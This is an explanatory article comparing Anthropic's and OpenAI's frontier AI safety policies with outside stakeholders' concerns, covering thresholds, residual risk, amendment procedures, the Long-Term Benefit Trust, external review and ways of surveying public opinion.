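# How well AI developers' internal safety policies match the concerns of outside stakeholders

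## What safety policies are, who has a stake in them, and what a match means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Many frontier developers publish a safety policy, a document explaining how the company will identify, judge and reduce severe risks from its own models, and when it will hold a model back. Companies call this document a scaling policy, a preparedness framework or a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published policies.

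A company's managers decide what goes into its safety policy, but other people bear most of the risk. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would never have bought the product or read the policy. That is a reason to ask whether the policies match outsiders' concerns. The answer depends a good deal on which outsiders are considered and what counts as a match.

### One model, from test to decision

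A hypothetical developer has nearly finished training a model called Kestrel. Long beforehand, its staff wrote a threat model, an account of the steps by which AI could lead to severe harm. In this one, a person with basic laboratory training uses the model to make a known biological weapon. The staff used the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. Developers mostly express their thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Kestrel's developer has borrowed that wording.

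The developer now tests the model by giving forty biology students a planning task built around a harmless organism. Twenty may use only the web. The other twenty may also use a copy of Kestrel that never refuses a question, since a later attacker may well find a way round the refusals. Four students in the web group produce a workable plan, compared with eleven in the Kestrel group. Even this result may understate what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may draw more out of the same model later.

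The wording does not settle whether eleven against four counts as "meaningful" help. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' early assessment of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, criticized such phrases because reasonable people will read them differently and a company that has to pay for safeguards has an incentive to exploit the ambiguity. Kestrel's developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it treats the model as if it had. OpenAI reports having done the same with some of its models.

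A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. The developer trains Kestrel to refuse certain questions, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, and opens the full biology functions only to laboratories it has checked. It also tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief who copied them could run Kestrel without any of the other safeguards.

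The risk left after all this is the residual risk. Thirty hired testers try to get round the safeguards, and two succeed. Suppose the staff estimate that, without safeguards, the chance of a mass-casualty attack with Kestrel's help is 1 in 2,000 a year, and that real attackers do about as well as the testers. The safeguards then stop fourteen attempts in fifteen, which leaves a residual risk of 1 in 30,000 a year. The developer compares this with its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. If it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, Kestrel passes.

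The starting figure is close to guesswork. If the staff had started from 1 in 200, the same safeguards would leave 1 in 3,000, and Kestrel would fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledges in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that most risk estimates in this field are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts because historical data is lacking. Developers therefore tend to use words rather than numbers at this step too. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

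Finally, the officers and boards named in the company's policy decide whether to release Kestrel, restrict it to a few customers, delay it or stop training. OpenAI reached this point with a real model, Astra, in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a designation that called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

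If a rival already sells a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, Kestrel's developer might also argue that Kestrel makes little difference. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It leaves Kestrel's residual risk at 1 in 30,000 and changes only what that risk is compared with. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this reasoning can lead to "risk creep", in which many small additions, each judged harmless, add up to a large one.

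Real policies vary around this pattern. Of the twelve that METR examined, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

### Documents that are easy to confuse with a safety policy

Kestrel's developer will publish other documents, and a critic who looks for a concern in the wrong one may mistakenly conclude that the developer has ignored it.

A usage policy sets rules for customers, including what they may not do with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. So if the safety policy doesn't mention an everyday harm, the company may still have rules against it.

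A document on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the developer wants the model itself to act. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the text. Such a document might guide Kestrel's reply to a frank medical question, while the safety policy covers whether Kestrel should be on sale at all.

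A system card is a report on a particular model that includes its test results. The developer usually publishes it when the model is released, and readers can use it to see how the company applied its policy to that model. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

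Lastly, a legal compliance framework exists to satisfy a statute or an official code. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition in the compliance framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The compliance framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The categories in the 2025 Preparedness Framework don't include manipulation. Whether OpenAI's policies match an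 outside concern such as election interference therefore depends on which document is used for the comparison.

### Where the policies came from

Anthropic released the first of these policies in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped to write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. A few days later ARC Evals published its own general account of the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked how key stakeholders could verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and what opportunities third parties would have for critique. OpenAI followed with a first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish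 such documents. They agreed to state which risks they would consider intolerable and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports, to set the thresholds with governments and others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Developers revise these policies over time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

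### Who the stakeholders are

A stakeholder here is anyone outside a company's management with an interest in its safety decisions. The largest group is the public, who would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they use AI. Users want a model that works and doesn't harm them. Workers in other industries may care more about how the model affects their jobs. Governments are responsible for both national security and economic growth. Civil society organisations advocate for causes such as privacy or groups such as children. Independent researchers want enough access to check a company's claims. The company's own staff count only partly as stakeholders. They share the public's exposure to the risks and know far more about the models, but their careers, and often their savings, depend on the company.

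These groups want different things from Kestrel. A vaccine researcher needs detailed answers about viruses, while a resident of the same city may prefer that nobody can get such answers from a machine. The Frontier Model Forum describes an ongoing difficulty in that the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery can also lower the barriers to making a weapon. Giving vetted laboratories special access helps, but it leaves out competent researchers whose institutions are too small or too poor to pass the vetting.

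Stakeholders also disagree about openness. An independent researcher wants the full test results, while a security official may want parts of them kept secret. Anthropic lists public safety and national security restrictions among its grounds for redaction. Monitoring may divide stakeholders too. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour, including by its own employees. Most outsiders would presumably welcome this, but an employee who wants to discuss doubts privately with a colleague might not.

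No policy can therefore match "stakeholders" in general, and one has to ask whose concerns a company has heard. OpenAI says that in choosing which risks to track it uses feedback, where appropriate, from academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners. That list omits users, workers and the general public. Their absence may be defensible for a technical question, such as how a novice might culture a pathogen, but it is harder to defend when the question is how much danger is worth accepting.

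### Four kinds of match

A policy matches a group's concerns in the harms covered when it includes the harms that worry the group. A harm missing from the policy may be covered in the company's other documents, so one should check those before declaring a gap. Inclusion in the safety policy is still especially important, because a company may refuse to release a model under that policy.

A company and an outside group can also match in risk tolerance, meaning that they accept similar levels of risk. Two parties may fear the same pathogen and still disagree about whether a risk of 1 in 30,000 is low enough. To compare their tolerances, we need a figure, or at least a clear statement, from both. The Federation of American Scientists found in 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly declared a risk tolerance.

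Outsiders' concerns also involve a distinction between acceptance, which is what people in fact tolerate, and acceptability, which is what they could reasonably be asked to tolerate. If millions of people go on using Kestrel after its release, that is weak evidence of acceptance, since few of them have seen the residual risk estimate and those who never use Kestrel had no way to decline the risk. A survey can measure acceptance, but judging acceptability requires an argument about such things as who benefits, who would be hurt and what the alternatives are. People also sometimes reject a risk that may be acceptable, as when residents fight a telephone mast whose risk is tiny while relying on the network it serves.

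A policy matches a group's concern about having a say when the group can influence the decision as much as it thinks it should. One way to give outsiders influence is a deliberative forum, in which a group chosen to resemble a population receives information, discusses a question and then gives its views. Another is external review, in which people the company does not employ examine its risk assessment or conduct, with access to material the public does not see. External review can give outsiders some influence without control over the decision. For example, Anthropic's policy allows external reviewers to publish their disagreements with a Risk Report but gives them no power to stop a release.

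Finally, a match in conduct means that a company does what it has told outsiders it will do. A company can meet this test by following its stated procedures without achieving their purpose. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, and it specifies that the review will not judge substantive outcomes.

A company that consults stakeholders may follow its safety policy less faithfully than one that doesn't, as two invented companies illustrate. Alder convenes a deliberative forum of two hundred citizens and meets trade unions and patients' groups. It writes the harms they name into its policy and adopts the forum's limit on risk. When a rival launches a strong model, Alder skips the last month of required tests and releases its own. Birch consults nobody. Its managers write a policy on biological weapons and cyberattacks with a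 risk limit a hundred times stricter than the one Alder's citizens chose, and they keep to it even though this means cancelling two products.

| Kind of match | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Yes | In part |
| Level of risk accepted | On paper | No, stricter than the public asks |
| Say outsiders have | Over the text, not the release | None |
| Conduct | No | Yes |

Alder's breach affects more than the last row of the table. Because the company skipped the tests, it no longer knows whether the risk it is running is within the limit the citizens set, and their say over the text had little effect when it mattered. People would usually rather live near Birch, but Birch also has a mismatch on the level of risk, though it errs on the side of caution. A biosecurity group might welcome the strict limit, but patients waiting for a drug that one of the cancelled models could have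 helped to find have grounds for complaint, and no one at Birch consulted them.

Birch's good conduct also depends entirely on its current managers. A new chief executive could loosen the policy and then follow the looser version faithfully. There would still be a match in conduct, but outside stakeholders would have had no part in either decision.

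## How a safety policy is written and who takes part

How easily managers can loosen a safety policy depends on who may propose a change, who must agree to it and who is told about it beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on these points. At both companies, insiders write the policy, and most outside participants join later, when the company assesses a particular model.

Kestrel, the hypothetical model that helped eleven students reach a workable plan, illustrates the difference. If a biologist had persuaded the developer before the tests to replace the phrase "meaningful help" with a figure, she would have had input to the text of the policy. A colleague who read the students' plans and told the staff that they were underrating the model would have had input to a risk assessment. Neither of them could have stopped the release unless the developer had also made it conditional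 on their approval.

Input to a policy's text has a longer-lasting effect than input to an assessment, because the same threshold applies to later models. The text also limits what an assessor can achieve. If the policy has no threshold for manipulation, a psychologist who finds that Kestrel is very good at persuading people not to vote has no rule to cite. But where the wording is vague, much of the decision is left to the assessment. An expert who helps to judge whether eleven plans against four counts as "meaningful" may then have more influence than the person who chose the word.

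### How Anthropic changes its policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

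The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, also approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of possible breaches, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The same person can therefore interpret a threshold, apply it to a model, and propose changes to it.

A reasonable case for this arrangement is that people who apply a rule every day know where it fails. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also decided against having the board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too frequently. Outsiders would have struggled to notice either problem, but they would also struggle to tell whether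 a rule produces bad tests or is merely inconvenient. The only people outside management with a formal role in asking which it is are the trustees and the directors who are not managers.

Anthropic has used this procedure to issue nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes were minor clarifications, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. The same two officers and the same board handle both kinds of change.

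### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is the closest thing to an outside party in Anthropic's amendment process. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the Trust. Kahn (2026) reports on its newest member in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and expects Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure.

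The Trust's main power comes from a special class of shares, which let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the board wanted to raise the threshold for biological weapons, it would have to consult the trustees but could go ahead over their objections. The trustees could then replace the directors they elect, and the new board could restore the old threshold. That would be slow and disruptive, and trustees might well hesitate to do it over a small change in wording. NDTV Profit points out that they also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. Still, directors who know the Trust can remove them have a reason to take its objections seriously.

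Anthropic's seven co-founders limit this power because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's listing filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. If he is right about the override, the Trust's control over the safety policy depends for now on the cooperation of the founders and employees.

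Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose current members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, but the safety policy makes the full board responsible for approving changes.

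Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The board can do this without consulting those people. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

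In a few matters, the Trust has powers beyond being consulted. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval when it chooses external reviewers for a Risk Report, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request such a review itself. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they tell the board and the Trust promptly afterwards.

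If Kestrel's developer followed these rules, the trustees' power would depend on how it justified the release. If it argued that a rival already sold something just as dangerous, the trustees could withhold approval. If it argued that a residual risk of 1 in 30,000 a year was low enough by itself, they would hear about the decision only after the officers had made it.

Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose who reviews its judgement about a threshold, but not to change the threshold. The Trust's powers over Risk Reports come only from the policy, so the board could remove them by amending the policy after a consultation. The Trust's power to elect directors does not depend on the policy, because it comes with the Trust's shares.

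### How OpenAI changes its framework

OpenAI lets a larger group propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with California and EU rules. The group includes the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether proposed deployments are safe, along with the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department, working with others inside the company, oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs.

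OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It also presents them to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for compliance there. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update.

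In the "Update and approval process" section of its framework, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who must approve changes. The committee and the Irish board receive material updates "for oversight". Their members can presumably object, and managers would be unwise to ignore them, but their formal role is weaker than that of Anthropic's board, which must agree to a change. OpenAI also doesn't define "material", so someone inside the company must decide which changes are big enough to send to the directors.

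The companies also differ in when they publish changes. Outsiders may learn of a change to OpenAI's framework up to a month after the company begins applying it. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

Putting lawyers in charge suits a document whose purpose is legal compliance, but it probably affects which concerns lead to a revision. OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year. Its open-ended list of factors to consider includes changes in law or regulatory guidance, model capabilities and mitigation methods, as well as industry incidents and new best practices, but not public concern. A worry that spreads among parents or teachers would most likely affect the framework only after a law, an incident or an industry standard reflected it, unless one of the named officers took it up.

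None of these rules cover OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, so anyone tracking the company's rewrite of it can't rely on the 30-day rule.

### What the companies promise to ask outsiders

Both companies describe how they use outside advice in their risk assessments, but with different degrees of commitment. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains, and other stakeholders". Anthropic "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" on a draft Risk Report. Anthropic must also "obtain the approval of" the Trust for its choice of external reviewers.

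The more loosely a commitment is worded, the less outsiders can learn from a company's compliance with it. OpenAI could consult nobody about a new model and still follow its framework. Anthropic could skip outside feedback on one Risk Report without breaking its policy, but if it did so every time, a critic could fairly point to the word "usually" in the policy. Anthropic would clearly breach its policy if it appointed a reviewer whom the Trust had rejected.

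The word "trusted" also leaves a lot to Anthropic's discretion, since the company decides whom it trusts and names no one. Some discretion is sensible, because a Risk Report may contain details about weapons or security that Anthropic can't share with everyone who asks. But Anthropic may be least likely to send a draft to researchers who have publicly attacked it, even though they may be the most likely to find the report's weak point.

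OpenAI's term "other stakeholders" is potentially much broader and could include patients' groups or trade unions. But OpenAI does not say which stakeholders it means, and its examples are all technical: independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group.

All of this advice concerns risk assessments. Neither company's procedure commits it to consulting anyone outside the company about the policy's wording, except that Anthropic must consult the Trust.

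At Anthropic, at least, employees are better placed to comment than most outsiders. The company says it will ask for comprehensive internal feedback on each draft Risk Report and pass that feedback to the board and the Trust along with the report. At least 200 employees see the final version without redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Junior staff can use the feedback process to raise doubts about the company's assessment of a model, but they have no stated role in revising the policy.

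### The outsiders who have had influence

METR, an outside organization, helped write Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and also credits industry best practices and general standards for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both companies' policies therefore share a basic design that draws on METR's ideas, in which dangerous capabilities are matched with safeguards. The companies have revised their policies extensively since, so METR's early role does not make it a co-author of the current versions.

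In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data for the review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

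The disagreement shows how far this sort of influence extends. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, and readers will take that seriously because METR has seen the private evidence. But Anthropic's officers still make the official determination and propose how to define the threshold. The company had revised its definition for automated research in July, after further issues had, in its words, "come up in discussion". It did not name the people involved.

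METR's two roles might raise a question about its independence, since an organisation could be reluctant to criticise a system it helped to design. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, but it has no rule about people who worked on earlier versions of the policy. The concern seems fairly small in this case because METR's drafting work dates from 2023 and METR openly disputes one of Anthropic's judgements in its review.

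Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may spot things that a reviewer of a finished report would miss. But this access only lets them inform an assessment unless the company also gives them a say over the policy's text or the power to refuse approval.

OpenAI draws on feedback from outside bodies and experts at an earlier stage, when it chooses which risks to cover. These include the Frontier Model Forum and, for the Frontier Governance Framework, the European Commission. Such feedback comes closer to influencing the text than a comment on a single model does, since the framework's risk categories come out of the same process. But the Forum's members are developers, so its advice gives OpenAI the views of peers who face the same commercial pressures and will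 often share the same blind spots.

Rivals can also affect a policy without being consulted. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it clearly reduces the relevant risks by more than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Amodei describes a similar pressure in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, so it calls for a little caution. Even if it is accurate, this pressure gives influence only to people whom AI companies are competing to hire.

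The table below places each party according to what the two companies' documents and METR's review show.

| Party | Text of the policy | Risk assessments | Power to approve or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic consults it on changes | Receives briefings; can request external review | Approves reviewers and any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| METR | Helped write Anthropic's first policy; OpenAI drew on its proposal | Reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report | None |
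| Other outside experts | Feedback on which risks OpenAI's framework covers | Anthropic usually asks them; OpenAI may | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Feedback on which risks OpenAI's framework covers | No stated role | None |
| Governments | Feedback on risks; laws that OpenAI's framework must meet | No stated role | None under the policies, though they can legislate |
| Anthropic's employees | No stated role below the top officers | Comment on draft Risk Reports | None |
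| Readers and users | Comments after publication led Anthropic to clarify two passages | Users can report incidents to OpenAI | None |

### Comments from the public

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's amendment procedure includes a public comment period for drafts. Readers can write to the companies after a new version is out, and this sometimes leads to changes. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) credits readers of version 3.0 with noticing two unclear passages, which it rewrote in version 3.1 five weeks later.

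One of these passages concerned a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers could take it to mean that AI systems improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. These are different because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic explained that it meant AI systems improving twice as fast. It also clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it to.

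Anthropic thought neither edit significantly changed the substance. So the episode is decent evidence that Anthropic reads criticism and fixes its wording, but we can learn little from it about whether readers could have changed something the company wanted to keep.

Developers can argue against publishing drafts. The technology moves fast, and a company that had to consult the public before each of five revisions in five months might delay useful corrections. Early drafts of some security changes could also help attackers. A company could address both problems by consulting only on major rewrites and leaving out the sensitive parts. If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft a month early, readers would probably have found the same two ambiguities before the text took effect, and people with deeper objections could have raised them before the decision was final.

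Ordinary users are even less involved in writing the policy. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. But the company's procedure for amending its safety policy gives their answers no formal role.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU opened the drafting of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to outside participants. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting under the European Commission's AI Office. Nearly a thousand participants took part, including developers, smaller firms, academics and civil society groups, and they could comment on three drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025.

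Open drafting did not give everyone equal access. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society organisations had far fewer chances to make their case. Separate meetings can be useful, because the companies that have to carry out the rules know which tests are feasible. But they also gain the most from lenient wording, and a group that sees only the next draft can't tell whether a rule was changed because it was impractical or because the companies wanted it weakened.

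The Code is firmer than OpenAI's framework about outside input to assessments. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. OpenAI treats its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the document that the Code requires, but the framework states only that outside input "may include" independent evaluation. OpenAI's commitment in the EU still applies, but someone who read only the summary could easily think that outside testing was optional.

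Anthropic would like outside bodies to have more power than this. It argues that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the whole industry is probably to have third parties oversee all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. One reason it gives is that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. If a law gave an outside body the final decision, a developer could not get around a refusal by amending its own policy.

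## How the views of the public are found out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked large numbers of people what they want from AI. The weight those answers deserve in a safety policy depends partly on how the companies collected them. Developers learn different things from someone who answers a question on a phone in ten seconds than from someone who spends a weekend discussing it with strangers and experts.

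### Opinion polls

A pollster puts fixed questions to a sample of people and uses their answers to estimate the views of the whole population. This is a cheap way to hear from people who have never used a model like Kestrel, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review published by GovAI, examined how 112 studies of opinion on AI found their participants. Only 18% used a probability sample, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

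Wording can matter just as much. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether Kestrel's developer should release the model now or wait six months for more checks. Of these, 350 firmly want to wait, 300 firmly want it released now, and 350 have never thought about it.

One version of the question reads: "Should the company wait six months so that experts can check whether Kestrel could help terrorists make a biological weapon?" The mention of terrorists leads 250 of the undecided people to say yes, so 600 people, or 60%, favour waiting. Another version reads: "Should the company make hospitals wait six months for Kestrel, which could help find new drugs, while experts run more checks?" Only 100 of the undecided people say yes to this version, so the total falls to 450, or 45%. A campaigner could report that 60% of the public wants a delay, and the company could report that 55% opposes one.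 Both counts would be accurate, though only 150 people in 1,000 would answer the two versions differently. If the pollster had offered a "don't know" box and the undecided people had ticked it, neither side would have had a majority.

Many respondents to polls about AI are probably undecided, but pollsters often can't tell how many. Dreksler and colleagues found that many survey designers assume respondents are familiar with AI and don't measure what they know. AI is also an unusually broad subject, so when a pollster asks about it, one respondent may think of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car.

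Readers can also misinterpret a well-run poll. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked British adults to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 28% saw more risks, 14% saw more benefits and 43% thought the two were equal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses British figures from the same year for comparison and reports that a slight majority, 57%, think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. That is correct, but it would be equally correct to add the 43% to the other side and report that 71% think the risks outweigh or balance the benefits.

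The answer format also affects what surveys find. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and criticise an earlier survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, because that framing leaves little room for other concerns. They instead asked an open question about the one thing that worried each researcher most, and only 3% named existential risk. This format is also biased, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, which most people would find alarming, might still name misuse as the bigger worry.

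A single poll can't show whether opinion is stable. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States, though a German project surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Dreksler and colleagues also warned that people may not act on their answers. For example, someone who says AI should be allowed in hospitals may not want to use it there.

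### Making people choose between goods

Respondents to an ordinary poll can ask for both safety and new medicines because they don't have to give up either. Researchers can present such tradeoffs in a survey experiment, where they randomly vary what each respondent sees and attribute the average difference in answers to that variation. In a choice experiment, they use this technique to measure how people trade one good against another.

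For example, a researcher might show people two versions of Kestrel and ask which one the developer should release. One version would lead to a new antibiotic in three years but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack. The other would take six years and carry a 1 in 100,000 chance. Other respondents would see pairs with different delays and risks. Suppose that, over thousands of choices, each extra year of delay makes people 5 percentage points less likely to pick a version, and a tenfold cut in risk makes them 15 points more likely to pick it. On average, respondents would be treating a tenfold cut in risk as worth three years of waiting, so they would split about evenly between the two versions above.

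This is much closer to the decision a developer faces. But few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so some will pick whichever number sounds safer. The researcher also decides which considerations the question includes. If no version mentions who can afford the antibiotic, the results can't show that respondents care about it. And the average may hide a minority who would refuse the higher risk however soon the drug arrived.

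### Interviews, forums and consultations

An interviewer can ask respondents to explain their views, and people may bring up things the researcher never thought of. Interviews used to be expensive because someone had to conduct each one and read the transcript. AI systems can now do much of both, which makes very large interview studies possible. But a person or a model still has to sort the answers into categories, and different categories would produce different headline percentages.

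In a deliberative forum, organisers try to find out what people would think if they had more time and information. If Kestrel's developer wanted to know whether the public would accept a residual risk of 1 in 30,000 a year, it could hire an independent organiser to select 200 people who resemble the population. They would read a briefing that experts with opposing views had checked, discuss it in small groups, and question a biosecurity specialist and a vaccine researcher. They would answer the same questionnaire before and after the forum.

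Suppose support for releasing Kestrel fell from 55% before a forum of 200 people to 40% after it. Either figure could be off by about 7 percentage points through chance alone. The 55% is evidence of acceptance, because it estimates how the wider public feels now, and most of the public will never attend a forum. The 40% bears more on acceptability, because the participants had heard the arguments by then. However, its reliability depends on the briefing, and whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the result.

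In an open consultation, anyone can comment, as developers and campaigners did on the drafts of the EU's code. This is a good way to find mistakes and detailed objections, but a poor way to measure public opinion, because the people who respond are those with the most time or the most at stake. OpenAI similarly takes public feedback on its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits this feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism, with many changes since the first version in 2024.

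### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short rules for a chatbot and could add their own for others to vote on. The organisers combined the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the staff version, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

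OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each involve at least 500 participants. It supplied a list of questions, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and let teams write others. It limited the grants to model behaviour so that it could compare a model that followed the public's recommendations with one that didn't. It said the results would not be binding, at least for the time being.

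Nearly 1,000 teams applied to OpenAI's grant program. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment group, asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. *OpenAI x DFT* describes how the group compiled the participants' wisest moral intuitions into a "moral graph" that developers could use to train a model. Another team looked for rules that people of different political views could accept. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every guideline its American participants produced had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. Still, a few people in each session thought it was wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

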